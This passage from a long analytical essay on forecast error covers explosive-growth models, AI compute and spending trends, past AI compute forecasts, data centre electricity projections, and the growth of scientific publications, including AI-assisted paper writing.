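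These models give very different forecasts even over two decades. From 2019 to 2040, world output would grow 1.7-fold at 2.5% a year, 3.4-fold if Hanson's industrial mode continues with no new mode, and about 12-fold on Roodman's curve. Hanson and Roodman both fit the long record well, so most of the difference comes from the formulas they chose. New data can help rule out a formula, as slow growth since 1990 has begun to do for Roodman's. But transitions have been centuries or millennia apart, so nobody will soon have enough of them to estimate how often they happen or how much they speed up growth.

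In a short series with many regimes, the data can correct a poor choice of shared distribution, but with only two transitions, the forecaster's assumptions largely determine the answer. Treating the transitions as shifts between separate growth modes implies another large speed-up, treating them as parts of one accelerating process implies that growth should already be faster than it is, and treating them as unique events implies nothing about the next one.

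The older data also rest partly on assumptions. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies an estimated population of four million by a subsistence income of $400, and he gives such early figures an error range of plus or minus 100%. Between dates with income estimates, he assumes that income per person rises and falls with population. As a result, income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe by making workers scarce.

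De Long instead assumed that the relationship between income and population growth in the 19th and early 20th centuries held for all of earlier history. On this assumption, income per person rose from $404 in AD 1 to $494 in AD 1000. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a small fall over the same period, from $467 to $453.

Hanson's data may also contain an error. He replaced an old population estimate with a newer one of half a million people, which he dated to 750,000 BC. Roodman found that multiplying the area and population density behind the newer figure gives 9.65 million. He wrote to the researcher who had published it, who readily agreed that there was probably a mistake.

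Some of the conclusions are fairly robust to such problems. When Roodman lowered or raised all his figures in line with their uncertainty, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, the median explosion date moved only from 2047 to 2050 or 2043. The choice of starting point matters far more for the chance of a take-off. An eventual explosion was almost certain from the start when the data began in 10,000 BC, but had a 98% chance of never happening when they began in one million BC. Roodman suspects that one equation can't describe the economy both before and after the development of language, which is a judgement about where one regime ends and another begins.

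Such judgements can account for most of the tail probability in a forecast for AI compute. In the example at the start of this section, the chance of ending up at least ten times above trend after four years was about 2.5%, half of the 5% chance of a miss that large in either direction. Suppose a forecaster also gives a 5% probability to a new regime in which AI speeds up the production of more AI, and compute grows fivefold a year from the start instead of 2.5-fold. After four years, compute in that regime would be around 16 times the trend level, and the overall chance of a tenfold overshoot would rise to about 6%. More than half of that chance would come from the new regime, whose assumed probability no historical frequency can confirm.

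## AI compute: the record and the present limits

Forecasts of "AI compute" can refer to several quantities that grow at different rates. Training compute is the number of operations it takes to train one model. New compute counts the chips sold in a quarter, and the installed stock is the running total of those sales. The largest site is the data centre with the most computing power. The table gives the latest estimates from Epoch AI, which measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip 2.5 times as powerful as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.5.

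| Measure | Growth | Recent level |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 | About 10,000 times the 2020 level |
| New compute | 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after about sixfold in 2023 | 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Installed stock | Threefold in 2025 | About 20 million at the end of 2025 |
| Largest site | 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 | 1.5 million (Colossus 2 in Memphis) |

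Higher spending and better chips together account for the growth in training compute. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, which together imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. With the same improvement in chips, the growth in new compute implies that spending on it rises by about 68% a year. This is close to the growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which is about 70% a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

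Training compute can't outgrow the installed stock forever, because every training run uses part of that stock. OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the stock triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Their growth then has to slow to the stock's growth rate, unless the stock starts growing faster.

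In a slump, the total stock of compute falls below trend more slowly than new compute does, because old chips keep running. Buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If they added the same amount in each of the next four years, instead of 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, new compute in 2029 would be 39 times below trend, but the stock would be only 12 times below.

The record for computing power at a single AI site has grown faster lately. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. Since August 2024, the record has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million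 by then, so the record will fall behind its trend unless someone builds a larger site.

### Why 3.3 became 2.5

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year. In October it published an estimate of 2.5-fold. Both estimates use the number of H100-equivalents sold each quarter, and they differ mainly in the period they cover. The January estimate fits a straight line to the logarithms of sales since 2022, which includes the surge of 2023, while the October estimate starts in 2024.

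The January data already showed the slower pace. Combined sales for Nvidia and Google rose 5.9-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023. Total sales grew 2.6-fold a year between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

Gaps in the data also raise the January figure a little. The series includes sales by AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024, and they made up about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of that year. Excluding them throughout lowers the fitted growth rate by roughly a tenth.

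The January estimate had a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, which doesn't include 2.5. That range assumes a constant growth rate and reflects only how precisely the data determine it, so it was too narrow for a series that had just been through a trend break.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Earlier generations also brought gains in spurts. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

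More recent figures show no slump. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in compute capacity over the latest year at 2.6-fold. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If total sales that quarter were on trend at nearly 10 million, Broadcom's extra 1 million raised the total by about 10%.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

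In 2018, OpenAI's blog post "AI and Compute" drew attention to the rapid growth of the largest training runs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the doubling time in that post as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Extending that trend for four years gives 10,000-fold growth. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found actual growth of 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, which is about 280-fold over four years. The extrapolation would have been 35 times too high, or 16 times too high using the current figure of fivefold growth a year.

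OpenAI was describing past growth, so this comparison tests an extrapolation that a reader might have made in 2018, and the two data sets don't cover exactly the same kinds of models. Even so, the extrapolation was off by more than a factor of ten within four years, on the series that AI forecasters watch most closely. Epoch AI estimated that compute grew 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 11.8, so data from that period alone could not rule out the pace OpenAI described in 2018.

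Ajeya Cotra's forecasts erred in the other direction. Her 2020 report estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI, and she updated some of the inputs in 2022. In the same year, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts about similar quantities. The table compares Cotra's inputs with the median superforecaster's answers:

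| Quantity | Cotra | Tournament | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ in 2024 | Above both by 2023 |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Time for operations per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months since 2020 |
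| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.75 years |

The doubling times in the two forecasts cover decades, to 2050 or 2100, so a few fast years don't refute them. The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 are easier to score. Operations per dollar were already outside the tournament's 90% range by 2023. But that range measures uncertainty about the group's median forecast, not about the outcome itself. A value outside it shows that the median was wrong, but not that the forecasters had given the outcome less than a 10% chance.

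Part of the miss also comes from the tournament asking about retail prices, whereas Cotra allowed for large buyers paying a third to a half of the retail price. Her estimate rose nearly tenfold between 2020 and 2022, mostly because she assumed a better chip, larger discounts and more efficient use of the hardware. A forecaster who compared the two estimates without reading the reasons might have mistaken the increase for an extreme deviation.

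*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports Epoch AI's 2023 figure of $60 million for the cost of the largest training run. This was already above the tournament's median forecast for the end of 2024, but within its range of $10 million to $70 million. If the cost then rose 3.5-fold a year, it reached about $210 million in 2024, six times the tournament's median, and $740 million in 2025, only a quarter below Cotra's forecast.

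Cotra's forecast therefore probably did better, although she made it two years earlier and for a later date. She estimated what companies would be willing to pay for a transformative model, while many tournament forecasters multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. By 2022, Cotra had become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

Her largest error was probably in estimating algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 0.75 years, it falls about 40-fold in four years. Her halving times imply a fall of only 2.2-fold to 4-fold. She had said that she spent very little time on this input.

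Later scoring of the tournament shows the same pattern for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given it 24.6%. The published results include no score for training cost or chip prices.

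Forecasts of new climate technology were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so after only two years the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Carbon capture was a tiny industry in which a few delayed plants could account for most of the error, so this result is better evidence about very young series than about AI chips. Across the resolved questions, neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

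These cases show that tenfold misses within five years happen in series like these. We can't estimate a base rate from them, because people remember them for their errors and because Cotra's and the tournament's misses share a cause. Cotra and the tournament's forecasters both expected AI to grow more slowly than it did.

### Chips, power and sites

Shlyakhter suggested using outside constraints to cut off implausibly long tails. Construction time is one such constraint on AI compute. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a company that decides today to expand will get the computing power around the end of 2028.

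Chip makers can't respond instantly either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Extra capacity for making the processors themselves would not have raised output much.

Power limits the total less strictly than it might seem, because chips keep becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, compared with seven months for computing power. At the largest sites, computing power per watt has therefore risen by about 43% a year. (The next section covers forecasts of electricity use.)

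Local opposition has also become a constraint. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. A ban in one town mostly moves a project elsewhere. If restrictions spread to whole states, they could delay many companies' projects at once, since 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

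Forecasters disagree about how much these limits will matter even in 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add 43 gigawatts of capacity that year, while the investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25. To compare these forecasts with the trend in new compute, we can roughly convert gigawatts to H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts and about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or about 1 million per gigawatt. If computing power per watt keeps rising by 43% a year, each gigawatt added in 2027 will hold about 2 million H100-equivalents.

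On that assumption, 43 gigawatts would hold about 88 million H100-equivalents and 25 gigawatts about 51 million. If new compute stays on trend, buyers will purchase around 83 million in 2027. SemiAnalysis's figure is close to the trend and Gerstner's is about 40% below it, provided both count only AI capacity. A 40% shortfall is a log error of about −0.2 OOM, which is far from extreme.

### What the trend would cost

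Money is a tighter limit over five years than over two. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, spending must grow by 68% a year for new compute to grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending would reach about $8 trillion a year after four years and $13 trillion after five.

For new AI compute to reach ten times its trend level after five years would take about $130 trillion a year in spending, more than the world economy produces today. That would be possible only if chips became cheaper far more quickly or the economy grew at an unprecedented rate, as in the models of explosive growth. A tenfold shortfall could happen under much more ordinary conditions. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, new compute would grow by 49% a year and set a record every year, but after five years it would be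 one-thirteenth of its trend level.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If lenders and shareholders then refused to provide more money, these five companies could still spend roughly as much as their operations brought in, so their spending would grow more slowly but would not collapse. Smaller cloud companies with less income of their own would have to cut back more.

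In August 2026, Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Falling share prices over the following months gave some reason to doubt this. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

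Later that month, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble in one place to spread.

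A fall in share prices raises the cost of capital for every builder at once, though it doesn't by itself cancel chip orders. Share prices fall in many months without any later change in construction, so one autumn of falling prices is weak evidence that the trend has ended.

### Two years ahead and five years ahead

New compute is much less likely to end up far below trend in two years than in five. It would have to fall by more than a third from today's level to be at a tenth of its trend level after two years, but it could grow by 58% every year and still be at a tenth of trend after five.

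Construction already under way makes a large forecast miss within two years even less likely. Most large sites due to open by late 2028 need to be under construction by now. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a forecaster can add up their planned capacity. Companies can't exceed these plans by much because a new site would open too late. Abandoning the plans would also be expensive because companies have already paid for land, buildings and power connections.

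The table shows how far new compute would fall below trend if spending stopped growing immediately, or only after two more years on trend because of projects already under way:

| Years ahead | Spending stops growing now | Spending stops growing after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times below trend | On trend |
| 2 | 2.8 | On trend |
| 3 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 4.7 |

If growth is assured for the first two years, new compute stays on trend at the two-year horizon but is still nearly five times below trend at five years. Construction has not started on most of the sites that would open in 2031, so satellite images show almost nothing about them. For new compute to end up ten times below trend at five years, spending would have to fall by about 22% a year over the remaining three years.

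Two years of construction don't guarantee two years of chip sales, because a developer can leave a finished building half empty or cancel its chip order. The five-year result also depends on how quickly chips improve. If performance per dollar rose by only 30% a year, roughly its historical pace, new compute after five years would be about one-seventh of the trend level, even if the first two years were on trend.

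### What slower compute growth would do to AI capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the model leads to

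growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

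Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, flattening somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

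They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

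The results from 2026 fit the model poorly. The growth rate of time horizons has nearly doubled. Under the model, the growth rate of compute should have nearly doubled too, but the available data show no acceleration in either new compute or training compute. This comparison is an imperfect test because the model concerns the compute a developer uses for research and training, which can grow faster than the world total for several years. OpenAI, for example, quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025.

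Algorithms may also have improved for reasons other than more experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so it excludes any acceleration from AI systems doing research. If AI is now doing a growing share of the research, slower compute growth might delay capability much less than they estimate. Planners therefore can't assume that a shortfall in compute will cause an equal shortfall in what AI can do.

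### Missing data on training compute

Developers have largely stopped publishing how much compute they use for training. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Training compute estimates were available for all 35 systems with downloadable weights but missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system released in 2026. The sample includes many of the models that matter most for forecasting the frontier, though it is not a census.

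Epoch AI also acknowledges that it has little data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so the fivefold annual growth figure relies mostly on older models. If growth had slowed to threefold at the start of 2025, training compute would be below trend by a factor of 2.8 after two years, and public data might not show it. A wrong guess about one undisclosed training run could also produce an apparent deviation.

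Costa found only seven systems with both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which is very few for testing claims like those of Whitfill and colleagues. Data are missing more often for secretive developers, and the gaps become more common over time. A trend fitted to the remaining systems could therefore miss a change that occurred mainly at the secretive companies.

New compute is easier to estimate because chip makers publish their revenue, but some of Epoch AI's inputs are still rough. For example, it assumes that Amazon received 575,000 Trainium2 chips in each of the third and fourth quarters of 2025, but is fairly confident only of the total over two years. These chips made up about 10% of new compute in the third quarter, so doubling their number would raise that quarter's total by only about 10%. An apparent tenfold deviation would require similar errors in the estimates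 for several large suppliers.

The choice of unit can matter more. Epoch AI also measures how much work chips can do when running AI agents, accounting for memory and the connections between chips. Capacity by that measure grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If both rates continued for four years, the two measures would differ by a factor of ten, so a forecast of "AI compute" that was right in one unit could be ten times too low in the other.

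## Data centre electricity and counts of research papers

Forecasters often predict one series from another that seems to drive it, such as electricity use from computing or the number of papers from the amount of research. These relationships can change. Data centres once multiplied their computing for most of a decade with hardly any extra electricity, and AI tools now let researchers write more papers without necessarily learning more.

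### The internet and the power grid

In a 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used 8% of US electricity, and they expected the digital economy to use half of it within a decade. One of their assumptions was that a typical personal computer with its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the 8% estimate item by item and found it about eight times too high.

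The forecast therefore started from a figure that was wrong by 0.9 OOM. Ranges based on past forecast errors don't cover a mistake like this, because they assume that the latest figure is roughly right.

Data centres did use more electricity each year after that, but the pace changed several times. The table shows yearly growth in the United States, calculated from the laboratory's successive reports:

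| Period | Growth in US data centre electricity use |
|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 14% a year |
| 2005–2010 | 4% |
| 2010–2014 | 1% |
| 2014–2023 | 13% |
| 2024–2030 (projected) | 23% |

The laboratory's 2016 report came out near the end of the calm period. It projected that data centres would use 73 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014. At that pace, they would have used about 75 TWh in 2023. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) put the actual figure at 176 TWh, 2.4 times as much. Several of the same researchers worked on both reports, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the error.

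### Computing divided by efficiency

A simple ratio explains how the line could be flat for years and then turn steep:

energy use = computing / efficiency

Efficiency here means computing per unit of energy. If computing grows 26% a year and efficiency grows 25%, energy use grows less than 1% a year (1.26/1.25 = 1.008).

Something very close to this happened worldwide. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, found that the number of computing workloads in data centres grew about 6.5-fold from 2010 to 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. The first row of the table gives the yearly growth rates that these figures imply. The other rows change one or both of them:

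| Growth in computing | Growth in efficiency | Growth in energy use | Energy use after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.4% a year | 25.5% a year | 0.7% a year | 1.06 times the start |
| 26.4% | 20% | 5.3% | 1.5 times |
| 26.4% | 15% | 9.9% | 2.1 times |
| 40% | 25.5% | 11.6% | 2.4 times |
| 40% | 15% | 21.7% | 4.8 times |

If efficiency had improved by 15% a year instead of 25.5%, which is still fast for any industry, electricity use would have doubled. Someone looking only at the actual electricity figures would have seen eight years of little change and calculated a very small standard deviation. Electricity use was stable because rapid growth in computing and rapid gains in efficiency happened to cancel, and either trend could change without the other.

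The trends are not fully independent. More efficient computing is cheaper, so people use more of it. If every 1% gain in efficiency leads to 1% more computing, the gain saves no energy. A forecaster who expects a breakthrough in efficiency should therefore raise the forecast for computing, though nobody knows by how much.

Some of the efficiency gains of the 2010s also can't be repeated. Companies moved their work from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which need much less energy for cooling. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, which can't fall below 1. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put the US average at 1.55 in 2018 and 1.45 in 2024, but at only 1.145 for facilities that serve AI equipment. Eliminating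 the remaining overhead at those facilities would save just 13% of their electricity.

Masanet and colleagues recognised that data centres' energy use might not stay flat. They calculated that the efficiency measures then available could offset almost all the extra energy needed for one more doubling of computing. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Data centers consume less energy than thought* quotes Masanet as expecting "enough remaining efficiency potential to last several more years". Masanet and colleagues criticised other analysts for claiming that data centres' energy use had doubled in the past decade and would triple or quadruple in the next.

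The critics were right about the past decade, but the forecast they criticised may still prove roughly correct. On the IEA's current path, the world's data centres will use about 725 TWh in 2028, 3.5 times the 2018 figure. However, the analysts extrapolated the growth of data and internet traffic, while most of the later increase came from AI chips that hardly existed in data centres at the time. Even if the forecast proves correct, it would therefore be weak evidence for their method.

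### The upturn

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, published in April 2025, estimates that data centre electricity use grew 12% a year over the five years to 2024, when it reached 415 TWh. That rate implies about 235 TWh in 2019, so the upturn began at about the time the paper on the flat decade appeared. The IEA's update a year later estimates that use grew 17% in 2025, and 50% in data centres that focus on AI.

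The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Even so, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, they would have had to handle at least 15 times as many tasks to use that much, but the major AI companies reported only about three times as many active users.

Much of the gap probably comes from heavier tasks. Generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long assignment, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If all requests start as short text answers and 1% of them then become tasks that need 1,000 times as much energy, the average request needs about 11 times as much energy as before, which cancels a year of tenfold efficiency gains. Energy per task is therefore a poor basis for a forecast unless the forecaster also predicts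 what people will ask AI to do.

Chip sales don't match electricity use exactly either. Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If AI-focused data centres used only 50% more electricity that year, their computing power per watt would have had to double, but at the largest sites it has risen by about 43% a year. Many of the chips bought in 2025 were probably not running for most of that year. The two estimates may also cover different buildings.

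### Official ranges for 2030

The table gives the newest official projections for 2030, along with the IEA's 2025 cases for 2035:

| Projection | Central figure | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, United States in 2030 | 649 TWh | 521 to 843 TWh |
| IEA, world in 2030 | 950 TWh | Highest case now below 1,250 TWh |
| IEA, world in 2035 | About 1,200 TWh | 700 to more than 1,700 TWh |

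In the highest case in the IEA's 2025 report, data centres use about 1,250 TWh of electricity in 2030. The 2026 update moves that case closer to the central figure, because shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections make very fast growth less likely in the next few years. The IEA thinks an even higher case than before is possible after 2030.

The US range runs from 20% below the central figure to 30% above it. Smith and colleagues built it by setting all the uncertain inputs to their lowest values, then all to their highest. They call this a stress test and attach no probability to it. They leave out technological breakthroughs, changes in the market and limits on chips or grid power because they have no data to quantify them. These are the most likely causes of an extreme deviation, so the range mainly covers uncertainty about how today's equipment behaves.

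A fairly ordinary slowdown would put electricity use in 2030 below this range. Smith and colleagues' growth rates imply about 302 TWh in 2026. If use then grew by 13% a year, as it did from 2014 to 2023, it would reach 494 TWh in 2030, below the lower limit of 521 TWh. The IEA's figure for the United States is lower still, at about 430 TWh according to Smith and colleagues, although the methods are broadly similar. They attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship.

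The largest single uncertainty tested is how much power AI servers draw when idle. In the central case, servers that answer users' requests are busy 20% of the time by 2030, and an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy server drew its full rated power, average draw would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36% of rated power. Some industry experts think idle servers draw much more, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. If servers are busy 30% of the time and draw 30% of their rated power when idle, the average rises to 51%. These assumptions raise total data centre electricity use in 2030 from 649 TWh to 782 TWh. Nobody has enough measurements from commercial data centres to tell which assumptions are right.

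The number of chips is uncertain for a different reason. Manufacturers are selling fewer but larger and more expensive chips. Between one edition of the industry data and the next, forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half, while forecasts of the revenue from those chips rose. A forecaster who counted chips would have recorded a shortfall of up to half, although the new chips may use about as much power in total. Smith and colleagues therefore convert future high-end chips into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, based on silicon area.

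They also count custom AI chips shipped worldwide, such as Google's TPUs, as if all of them went to the United States, because there are no data on how many go elsewhere. Replacing the US part of the IEA's world projection with their 649 TWh would raise the world total to about 1,170 TWh, but would count some chips twice.

In the IEA's 2025 report, modest differences in annual growth again separate the highest and lowest cases for global data centre electricity use in 2035. From 485 TWh in 2025, use would have to grow 3.7% a year to reach the lowest case of 700 TWh, and 13.4% a year to reach the highest case of 1,700 TWh. In the lowest case, companies adopt AI more slowly, and electricity use levels off because efficiency gains once again offset most of the extra computing. A forecaster who dismisses this case because AI is booming would be assuming that rapid growth will continue, just as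 forecasters in the late 2010s mistakenly assumed that flat electricity use would continue.

### Three centuries of scientific papers

Records of scientific publications go back much further than those of data centres, and for most of that time their growth looks regular. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), the historian Derek de Solla Price plotted the total number of scientific journals founded since 1665. About ten had been founded by 1750, 100 by the early 1800s, 1,000 by the middle of that century and 10,000 by 1900. A tenfold increase every 50 years is growth of 4.7% a year, or a doubling every 15 years.

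Price didn't think this could last. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he pointed out that the number of scientists was growing much faster than the population. Another hundredfold increase, which he put less than a century away, would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He therefore expected the exponential curve to bend into an S-shape.

Price's argument about limits is sound, but it gives no useful date for the slowdown. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) combined four publication databases and found that the number of publications had grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years. Growth in the decades after Price wrote was no slower than that average. His deadline has not passed, so growth may still slow, but a forecast that it would level off by 1980 would have been badly wrong.

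The average growth rate combines periods of faster and slower growth. Bornmann and colleagues got the best fit to their data by dividing the record into four or five segments, each with its own growth rate. They link the changes to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. In an earlier study, *Growth rates of modern science* (2015), Bornmann and Mutz found three phases. Growth was below 1% a year until the middle of the 18th century, 2% to 3% until the period between the world wars, and 8% to 9% from then until 2010.

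Both world wars reduced the number of papers, but the lasting effect was small compared with the tenfold increases in Price's curve. Price's plot of the summaries published in *Physics Abstracts* shows that growth returned to its earlier rate after each war, but the count stayed below the old curve. If a war stops growth for five years in a series that normally grows 4.7% a year, the series ends up 20% below its old trend, a log error of −0.1 OOM.

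The choice of what to count affects measured growth more than the wars did. The 8% to 9% in the 2015 study comes from counting the works that scientists cited between 1980 and 2012 by year of publication. Scientists forget many old papers and cite recent ones more often, which makes past growth look faster than it was. When Bornmann and Mutz instead counted the papers published from 1980 to 2012 in a single database, the Web of Science, growth was only about 3% a year. That figure may be too low, since the database covers selected journals and can miss growth in new ones. Over 50 years, growth of 3% a year multiplies a series by 4.4 and growth of 8.5% multiplies it by 59, so the choice of count alone could change the result more than tenfold. Price's curve also depends on what he counted, since it included journals that had closed.

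### More papers per author

AI writing tools have changed how much work a paper takes. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues estimated how widely researchers use these tools by looking for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release. They measured how far the use of these words exceeded earlier trends in 15 million abstracts, and calculated that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The true share could be much higher, because many AI-edited abstracts contain none of these words.

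In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how AI use affects researchers' output, using about 2.1 million papers from three servers where researchers post work before peer review. They used a text detector to date each author's first AI-assisted paper, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adopters posted about 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences.

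These figures may overstate the effect, since researchers with several papers to finish have more reason to start using AI. Even if the figures are right, the effect on the total number of papers is moderate. If half of all authors adopted AI and wrote 36% more, the total would rise by 18%. That equals about four years of growth at the long-run rate, but a forecast that missed it would have a log error of only 0.07 OOM.

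Rising submission counts are harder to attribute to AI. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, received about 21,600 submissions in 2025, 38% more than the year before. But its submissions also grew by about 40% in 2020, before ChatGPT, because the field was expanding. The Scholarly Kitchen tracked journal submissions in early 2026 and reported a 20% rise at the largest journals. These figures are more suggestive of an AI effect because the submissions came from many fields.

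Far larger increases have occurred in narrow areas. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes health data on thousands of people in a form that software can read directly. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many papers used NHANES to link a single factor, such as a vitamin level, to a single disease. The search found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. That is a 47-fold increase, or 1.7 OOM, in three years. The researchers suspect AI tools and paper mills, which are businesses that produce papers for sale, but they couldn't show how each paper was written.

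The extra papers added much less than 47 times as much knowledge. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 of them that reported links to depression. When they applied a standard correction for the number of links tested, only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

### Whether more papers mean more results

The number of papers was growing faster than the range of ideas well before AI could write papers. *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (Milojević, 2015) measures the range of ideas in a field by counting the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of title phrases from different years. Over a century of physics, astronomy and biomedicine, that range did not keep pace with the exponential growth in papers. Steady yearly gains in US productivity, despite a large increase in research effort, also suggest that ideas grew more slowly than papers.

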